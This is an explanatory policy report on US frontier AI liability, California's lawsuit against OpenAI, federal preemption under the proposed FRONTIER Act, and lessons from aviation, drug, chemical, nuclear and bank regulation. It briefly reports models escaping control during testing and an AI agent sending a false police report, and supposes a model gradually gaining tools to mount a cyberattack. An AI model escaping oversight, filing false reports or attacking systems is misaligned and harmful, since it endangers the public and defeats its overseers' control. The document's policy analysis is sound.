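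The Act would not let private citizens or businesses sue a developer. The hospitals in the opening example would have to rely on state law, which the Act leaves in place where it applies to businesses generally.

### Negligence and strict liability

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability mainly to defective products and unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

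The choice between negligence and strict liability affects what a careful company does. Suppose reasonable safeguards would cut a model's expected harm from $500 million a year to $100 million. Under negligence, a developer that installs them owes nothing for the remaining $100 million. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm, so it has a reason to look for better safeguards or to withhold a model that earns less than the harm it does. But a developer collects only part of a model's benefits, so if it must pay for all of the harm, it may withhold a model that does more good than damage.

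Both kinds of claim are hard to apply to AI. To prove that a product's design is defective, a victim often has to identify a safer alternative. The National Law Review notes that AI developers may argue that this test doesn't fit because nobody can trace an answer to a particular piece of programming. A victim could respond by pointing to a safeguard the developer left out, such as a filter or monitoring system.

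Courts have begun to hear such cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed her son's suicide on his conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her negligence and strict liability claims go forward, according to the National Law Review. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

Victims of a catastrophe would face further obstacles to compensation. If a terrorist used the model, the developer would argue that the terrorist, not the company, caused the deaths. Courts often accept that argument unless the crime was foreseeable. Negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial losses, so a shop that lost sales because a cyberattack disabled its bank might recover nothing.

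The FRONTIER Act's paperwork would help victims with some of this. A developer could hardly call an attack unforeseeable if it had predicted the attack in its own risk assessment. If the developer had ignored a fix that an independent verification organization (IVO) recommended, a jury would probably see that as strong evidence of carelessness.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it has followed specified rules. The strongest version bars lawsuits against a company that complied. Under a weaker version, courts presume that the company was careful, but the victim can prove otherwise. Safe harbors make costs more predictable and reward compliance. But in a field where the rules are new and developers write many of them, a company could follow a poor safety framework and escape responsibility for the resulting harm.

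OpenAI says that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors". The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower ones, such as protection for a developer that adopted every safeguard CAISI recommended. Under Anthropic's stricter plan, complying with federal law would give a company no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability under state law. A developer could still show a jury its good audit results, but the jury could decide that they weren't enough.

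The Institute for Security and Technology says OpenAI's blueprint takes a position but doesn't set a standard, because it doesn't specify how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or whether compliance would count as evidence of care. It also criticizes OpenAI for tying accountability to "severe harms", when most liability law depends on how the defendant behaved. Under that approach, a careless developer that caused moderate damage might owe nothing.

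The FRONTIER Act gives developers no safe harbor, but it gives IVOs immunity except for willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. If a developer went bankrupt, victims could therefore rarely recover anything from the IVO that had approved its precautions.

### Harms larger than a company can pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance each year of causing an epidemic with losses of $13 trillion. The expected loss to the public is $13 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would save the public $6.5 billion a year. It would save the developer only $250 million, so a company that considered only its own finances wouldn't buy it.

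In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to hold developers liable for risking catastrophes whose damages they could never pay. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. If $12.5 billion of the expected yearly loss from a careless practice comes from damages the developer could never pay, and the practice also causes 20 minor incidents a year, the punitive damages would be $625 million for each incident.

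Punitive damages based on the risk of a disaster would make the developer pay while it still had money, and before anyone died. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and experts disagree widely about such estimates. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm, so an incident that did $1 million of damage would usually support less than $10 million in punitive damages.

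Compulsory insurance is a more familiar approach. If a developer had to carry $5 billion of cover and its insurer estimated a 1% yearly chance of a full claim, the annual premium would be at least $50 million. A filter that halved the risk would save the developer about $25 million a year, and the insurer would want proof that the filter worked. But insurers base prices on past claims, and there are none for catastrophic AI accidents. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, which insurers try to avoid. Insurance could therefore help with the hospital attack but not with the epidemic.

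Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. In the 1950s, electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors that might expose them to ruinous claims, and private insurers would cover only part of the risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, owners must carry $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide about $15.5 billion.

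The companies owe nothing beyond that amount, although the law commits Congress to consider further help for victims. In return for the cap, companies give up most of their legal defenses after a serious release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, so no accident has drawn on the shared fund.

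A similar fund for AI could be larger. If the five biggest developers each promised up to $20 billion, the fund could cover the losses from the hospital attack more than 30 times over. Each company would also have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. But $100 billion is less than 1% of the loss from the epidemic, and a cap on liability would remove any financial reason to prevent damage beyond it. Nuclear companies received their cap because they would not build without one. AI developers are already building, so Congress could create the fund without a cap. The FRONTIER Act does not require insurance or create a fund for victims.

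### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that a state can sue an AI company under laws written long before frontier AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

One claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls on its experiments while it tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment with exploitable flaws. The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta argues that the company's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet and the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

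Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

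The size of that penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead counted a misleading statement to each of 100,000 customers as a violation, the maximum would be $500 million. California courts have used the second kind of count. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

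OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. These improvements could help OpenAI argue that the nuisance is over. The point about other labs is weaker, at least by analogy with negligence law. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the tugboats' owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them either.

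Four nonprofit groups have sued the other labs as well. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The incidents it lists include a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs such as these groups must show that they lost money or property to sue under this law.

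Other states have brought broader claims over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's June suit included claims of negligence and strict liability, and sought damages as well as penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could deter an executive who would not fear a corporate fine. Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

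California's case is at an early stage. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the court has not ruled on them. Even a complete victory would probably not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own case for damages. The most valuable result would be an injunction requiring OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests. But the injunction would bind only OpenAI, and a judge without a technical staff would have to decide what safe testing requires.

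## Would federal law replace state law?

The only binding safety rules for frontier developers are state laws, so a federal statute could either add to those rules or weaken them. A federal floor might require incident reports within 72 hours and let California require them within 24. A federal ceiling would stop California from setting a deadline shorter than 72 hours, even if its legislators thought 72 hours was dangerously slow.

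### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and courts recognize three ways a federal statute can displace, or preempt, a state law. One is express preemption, in which Congress specifies in the statute which state rules it overrides.

Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer delay a public report while it shares a model confidentially for security reasons. If a state demanded immediate publication, a court could find that the state rule defeated the purpose of the delay. Conflict preemption can apply even when the federal law sets only a minimum standard that states may exceed.

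Field preemption applies when federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that courts infer Congress left no room for state law. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2012 to strike down an Arizona penalty for immigrants who failed to carry registration papers.

### The campaign against state AI laws

In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI without putting federal rules in their place. Their budget bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, and a compromise would have cut that to five. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Republican leaders dropped a second attempt from the annual defense bill in December. During that attempt, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) predicted that any new moratorium would need to come with substantive federal policy to have a realistic chance of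 passing.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, so the order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department was to give the task force a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order singled out only one law, a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination.

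In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado statute, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the statute violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempts some efforts to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department didn't tell Axios whether the task force was responsible for the intervention.

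Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered an injunction, and legislators later replaced the law with a milder one. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration was still citing the repealed version in July, in a proposal against state AI laws. In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

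Neither case concerns catastrophic risk. The administration has had more effect on frontier safety through political pressure. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, died in the state senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Fiefia later unseated a state senator despite the White House's opposition to his bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

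### How the plans treat the states

| Plan | What states could no longer do | When the limit would apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Enforce most laws restricting AI | For ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act draft | Specifically regulate the development of AI models | For three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Impose "new" duties on disclosure, auditing or incident reporting | From enactment, with no end date |
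| OpenAI | Set their own frontier safety rules | Once a federal framework exists |
| Anthropic | Depends on what Congress enacts | Only after federal rules match its plan |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Nothing, if their rules are stronger | No ban |

The June draft would have stopped states from "establishing, continuing in effect, or enforcing" laws that specifically regulate model development, including laws stricter than the federal rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) called the arrangement "cooperative federalism" because state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

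The ban would also have affected laws that have little to do with catastrophes. The sponsors said it would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court had struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, courts might strike down a child-safety rule for chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock was more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He would have accepted a "one-to-one" trade, in which federal rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

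The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that trade. OpenAI favors something similar but wants states to align with one another in the meantime. In the company's position statement, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that states could create a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. States would leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts, and keep experimenting in areas such as youth protection and energy. OpenAI has not strictly followed this advice, since a month later it asked California to add a monitoring duty to SB 53.

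Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). If Congress applied this condition literally, the FRONTIER Act wouldn't meet it, because the bill has no whistleblower protection and doesn't require public risk reports every six months.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors prefer a floor, and Trahan has also moved toward one since July.

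### What section 9 would block

Under Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text, no state or city could "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what they disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments of how they manage it, and incident reports to governments.

States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies' AI. California could therefore still sue OpenAI for unfair competition, and the eight states that sued the company in October could still use their laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes those suits as a sign that attorneys general are more willing to act quickly against AI developers. SB 53's ban on retaliation against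 whistleblowers would probably survive too, since it mainly concerns what employees report.

The FRONTIER Act's wording on incident reports is broader than the sponsors probably intended. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", even if the incident isn't catastrophic or the model isn't a frontier one. The Act might therefore block a state from requiring developers of diagnostic AI to report failures that endanger patients, without creating a federal duty to replace that rule. A general law requiring all makers of medical devices to report failures would survive. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, warned that drafting problems could extend the ban to safety laws for patients and consumers. Limiting the clause to catastrophic risks from frontier models would solve this.

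The ban is surprisingly narrow in another respect. If California revived SB 1047's prohibition on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the new law wouldn't necessarily require any disclosure, audit or report, so it would seem to fall outside all three subjects. But California couldn't require a developer to get state approval before release, because section 9 counts approvals as part of auditing.

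A developer could still challenge the revived ban by arguing that a state rule based only on risk obstructs the federal standard, which also takes benefits into account. It could also point out that section 9 protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers' training or release of models. That condition limits an exception and doesn't create a separate ban, but a court might take it as evidence of what Congress wanted.

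### Whether SB 53 would survive

The effect on existing laws depends largely on the word "new", which the bill doesn't define. It could mean obligations that states create after the Act passes. SB 53 would then stay in force, but California couldn't strengthen its incident-reporting rule to cover an escape like the one in July 2026. Illinois's audit requirement would be hard to classify, because legislators approved it in 2026 but it doesn't take effect until 2028.

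"New" could instead mean anything beyond what federal law requires. California could then keep the parts of SB 53 that match the Act but couldn't enforce the requirement for a plain description of each incident, because the Act has no such requirement. A court could also decide that the ban covers every state obligation on these subjects, old or new, though judges usually avoid readings that give a word no effect.

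The drafting history suggests that existing state laws would survive. The June draft would have expressly stopped states from "continuing in effect" their laws on model development, but the sponsors removed that phrase in July. However, the bill still uses the word "enforce", and its sponsors promised uniformity. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praising the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Standards would not be fully uniform if three state laws survived.

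The text more strongly supports keeping existing state laws in force, but developers would have a good enough case to sue. Congress could prevent years of litigation by naming the state laws it wants to keep or replace.

### How long the gap could last

If the ban covers existing laws, it would begin before most of the federal rules. Section 9 has no start date, so it would take effect when the bill became law. Suppose the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and the first independent verification organization (IVO) received its license a year later.

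| Duty | State rule that could lapse | When the federal version would start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | California, New York and Illinois | December 28, 2027, when the reporting system is due | About 6 months |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | California and New York | December 2027 to March 2028 | 6 to 9 months |
| Safety frameworks | California and New York | July 1, 2028 | 12 months |
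| Compliance audits | Illinois, from January 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028, the deadline for hiring an auditor | At least 6 months |
| Outside judgment of whether precautions are adequate | None | About the end of 2029 | About 30 months in which no state could require one |

Some federal duties, including transparency reports and the 24-hour reports to law enforcement, would apply from the first day. Developers would also have to report other incidents to the Commerce Department, but the system for submitting those reports might not exist for six months. Developers would probably leave their safety frameworks online, but for a year no government could fine them for ignoring them.

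The gap could easily be longer, because section 9 would apply even if the Under Secretary missed the deadlines, as CISA did with its incident-reporting rule. The bill also sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO, and in the meantime states could not require an outside judgment of developers' precautions.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) welcomed the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Congress could do this one subject at a time. For example, it could end state audits only after the first federal audits were complete. Developers and an administration that disliked state rules would then have a reason to get the federal system working quickly.

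### The arguments for and against a single standard

Supporters of preemption argue that different state rules waste money, especially for start-ups. Lehane makes this argument on behalf of OpenAI, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that proponents of the June draft also expected consistent standards to support innovation. The argument is weak for the existing state frontier laws, because they are nearly identical and their heaviest duties apply only to large companies. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets both the New York and California deadlines.

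If many states required their own audits, they would strain the small supply of specialist auditors more than developers' budgets. Suppose ten states each wanted a yearly audit as large as METR's 27.5-week study of Anthropic. At $10,000 a week, the ten audits would cost a developer $2.75 million, about what Anthropic recently took in every 20 minutes. Auditing five developers this way would occupy about 30 full-time specialists, and the field has very few. Congress could avoid the duplication by requiring states to accept a federal audit, while still letting them ask for information the audit left out.

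A better argument for federal control is that the risks are national. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House's March 2026 framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. A model trained in Texas can help someone attack a hospital in Ohio, and state officials usually can't see the classified information needed to test it for weapons risks. States also have fewer experts. Bullock notes that xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a very general safety framework, and that Illinois's law doesn't expressly let officials write detailed rules for auditors.

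These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but a federal floor would provide the same expertise. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered model development the strongest case for federal rules, but thought that universal preemption was probably unnecessary and that state experiments with transparency might be valuable in the near term. That was before California's law passed, and the following year largely supports its view. Illinois added outside audits to the approach California and New York had used, and Virginia ordered a study of IVOs. These gave federal drafters working examples to borrow from.

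The need for uniformity is greatest when states regulate the design of models. A developer can send different reports to California and Texas, but it would be expensive to train a different model for each. If one large state banned models without a particular safeguard, developers might add it everywhere, and voters in the other 49 states would have had no say. Section 9 does little about this because it expressly restricts state rules on reports and audits but not bans on unsafe models. Congress could instead let states demand more information than federal law does, and limit any restrictions to rules that would force developers to build a different model for each state.

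## How do other dangerous industries compare?

Congress decided long ago how the government should oversee aircraft, medicines, chemicals, nuclear reactors and banks. The regulators in these industries differ in when they step in, what evidence they ask for and what powers they have once a product is in use. Yet people who call for "an FAA for AI" or "an FDA for AI" sometimes treat the aviation and drug agencies as if they did the same job.

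| Industry | What triggers review | Who must show what | Main evidence | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A new or changed design | The manufacturer shows that the design meets safety rules | Analysis, ground tests, test flights | Defect reports, compulsory repairs, grounding |
| Medicines | The first human trial, and later the first sale | The company shows that the drug works and is safe enough | Staged trials in people | Side-effect reports, new warnings, withdrawal |
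| Chemicals | Plans to make a new substance | The agency makes a finding, often without test data from the company | Computer models, comparison with similar substances | Limits on use, later reviews |
| Nuclear power | Plans to build or run a reactor | The owner shows that the public has adequate protection | Engineering and risk analysis | Inspectors on site, shutdown orders |
| Banking | Opening a bank, then continuous | The bank shows that it can survive losses | Accounts, examinations, stress tests | Orders to fix problems, closure |

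### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate for a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The process can be slow. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX 10 in October 2026, more than five years after its first flight. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) describes extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights.

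The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a design, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do some of the checks on its behalf. This practice, called delegation, came under scrutiny after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight, until the pilots lost control.

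The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how MCAS won approval. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Four Boeing employees in that role knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

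In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Within hours, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of responding employees who represented the FAA said they felt undue pressure.

These findings show that Boeing and the FAA used delegation badly, but not that delegation can't work. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA had not stayed closely involved. Its Boeing office had too few specialists, and they knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. A separate committee, appointed by the transportation secretary,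 warned against radical changes that could jeopardize a "remarkable level of safety", according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. In roughly the decade before the crashes, only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline.

The process itself also had a gap. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure. Under the rule for changed products, Boeing could certify parts of the MAX to older standards, some dating from 1967, and had to reassess only what it had changed and what those changes affected. The international reviewers found that this approach worked for separate changes but could miss how several changes interacted. The inspector general still lists an update to the rule as unfinished.

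After approving a type of aircraft, the FAA can order repairs to every plane of that type or ground them all. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them only after a second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

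The FAA has since tested whether it can trust Boeing to certify its own jets. It had taken away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 jets after a series of manufacturing lapses. In 2025 it began alternating weeks with Boeing in certifying some of the aircraft. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that over eight months the FAA saw comparable quality whoever signed, and returned the authority in July 2026. Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so its inspectors may have been unusually careful, but the FAA at least had data to base its decision on.

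### Medicines

A drug company has to submit evidence to its regulator much earlier. Before it tests a new drug on people, it must send its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days. If the FDA raises no objection, the trial can start, but the agency can halt it at any time. The first trial usually involves 20 to 100 people, the second up to several hundred and the third 300 to 3,000. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, which requires well-controlled studies showing that the drug works and that its benefits justify its risks.

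Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, including about 17 in the United States. Some of the American mothers had taken samples that the manufacturer gave to doctors before approval. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and put drug trials under federal control.

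The new system was safer but slow, and by the late 1980s patients with AIDS were protesting against the delays. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to act on 90% of applications within 12 months (Harvard News Office, 2008). The target for most drugs later fell to ten months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug still can't go on sale without approval. But fees now pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs, and Congress has to renew them every five years, so the FDA has a strong reason to meet its deadlines.

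In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn investigated whether this pressure affected safety. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. For drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines, the odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

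Withdrawals are rare, so the first of these estimates is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, the central estimate implies that about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline would be withdrawn, but the interval is consistent with anything from under 3% to 36%. The study also can't prove that deadlines caused the problems, because a drug with ambiguous evidence might both take longer to review and do more harm later.

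FDA staff wrote to the journal that the researchers' data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the conclusion. The researchers made corrections but maintained that the main pattern held. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. There is strong evidence that deadlines cause a rush of decisions, and suggestive but less certain evidence that the rush harms patients. As a remedy, Carpenter suggested more flexible deadlines and stable growth in the FDA's resources.

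Even an unhurried review misses some dangers. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people taking it has only about a 26% chance of including at least one such death. Regulators therefore depend on reports from doctors and on further studies. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order new studies and changes to warnings after a drug goes on sale.

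### Chemicals

Under a 1976 law, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance. If the EPA did not act in that time, production could begin. The company did not have to test the chemical first, and the EPA could demand tests only if it already had some evidence of risk or expected substantial human exposure. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA mostly relied on computer models and on what it knew about similar chemicals.

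In 2016 Congress reversed the default by requiring the EPA to make a formal finding on every new chemical before production can start. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If the chemical may present such a risk, or the EPA has too little information to judge, the agency must issue an order, which might require tests, protective equipment or limits on releases into water. The EPA must ignore costs and other factors unrelated to risk in making the finding, whereas the FRONTIER Act's standard weighs a model's risks against its benefits. If the EPA misses the 90-day deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still finish the review.

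Before the 2016 reform, by the EPA's account, the agency made formal safety findings on only about 20% of new chemicals. The law now requires one for every new chemical. Delays also grew. In *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the GAO found that the agency had finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022, partly because it had not planned for the staff it needed. Companies complained that the delays kept newer and sometimes safer substances off the market.

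It is much harder to tell how much harm the findings have prevented, and a required finding can still be a bad one. In 2022 the EPA approved fuels made from discarded plastic at a refinery in Mississippi. ProPublica later reported that the agency's assessment had put the lifetime cancer risk from breathing the emissions of one jet fuel at one in four. The EPA said this figure greatly overstated the danger. In 2024, after residents sued, the agency told a court it had substantial concerns about its approval.

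### Nuclear power and banking

Reactors and banks can become dangerous years after the government licenses them, so regulators watch them continuously. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor and has long kept at least two resident inspectors at every plant. They can enter nearly any area without an escort and see repairs as they happen. The NRC normally moves them after seven years at most, so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

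Close supervision did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected that its reactor might have the same kind of cracks as others of its type. They drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner run it until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Less than half an inch of metal lining was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

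Bank supervisors work in a similar way. Examiners review a bank's accounts and management, rate them and send the bank a confidential list of problems to fix. The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests to see whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession, which it can do without knowing how likely that recession is. If a bank has $10 billion of capital against $100 billion of risky assets and would lose $6 billion in the test's recession, its remaining capital would equal 4% of those assets. The minimum is 4.5%, so the bank must hold more capital in advance.

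Silicon Valley Bank had $211 billion of assets at the end of 2021, about three times as much as two years earlier. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Nearly all its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew $42 billion, and they tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank that morning. It was then the second-biggest bank failure in US history, as Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* noted.

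The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of its own role in supervising Silicon Valley Bank blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the dangers as the bank grew. Still, in November 2021 supervisors told the bank that its plans for a sudden loss of deposits were inadequate. In 2022 they lowered its ratings and began to draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, but had not delivered it when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. According to Finadium's summary, the review concluded that supervisors who identified problems did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

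The Federal Reserve also blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on a 2018 law and on its own decision to loosen rules for medium-sized banks in response to that law. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* disputes this and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's tightening of financial conditions. Under the older rules, the bank would probably have faced a stress test sooner. That test might not have helped, because the severe scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates, and rising rates ruined the bank.

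### What carries over to AI

An airliner's design is largely fixed when the FAA certifies it, and a drug's formula doesn't change once it is on sale. An AI developer, by contrast, may retrain a model, loosen a filter or connect the model to new tools several times a year. An agency that reviewed each change separately could repeat the mistake made with the MAX. For example, a developer might let a model remember earlier conversations in March, give it a web browser in May and let it run code without supervision in July. Each change could look minor, but together they might enable the model to plan and carry out a cyberattack over several weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer decides, at least at first, whether a change calls for a new risk assessment. Congress could also require a full reassessment after a set period, whatever the developer had changed.

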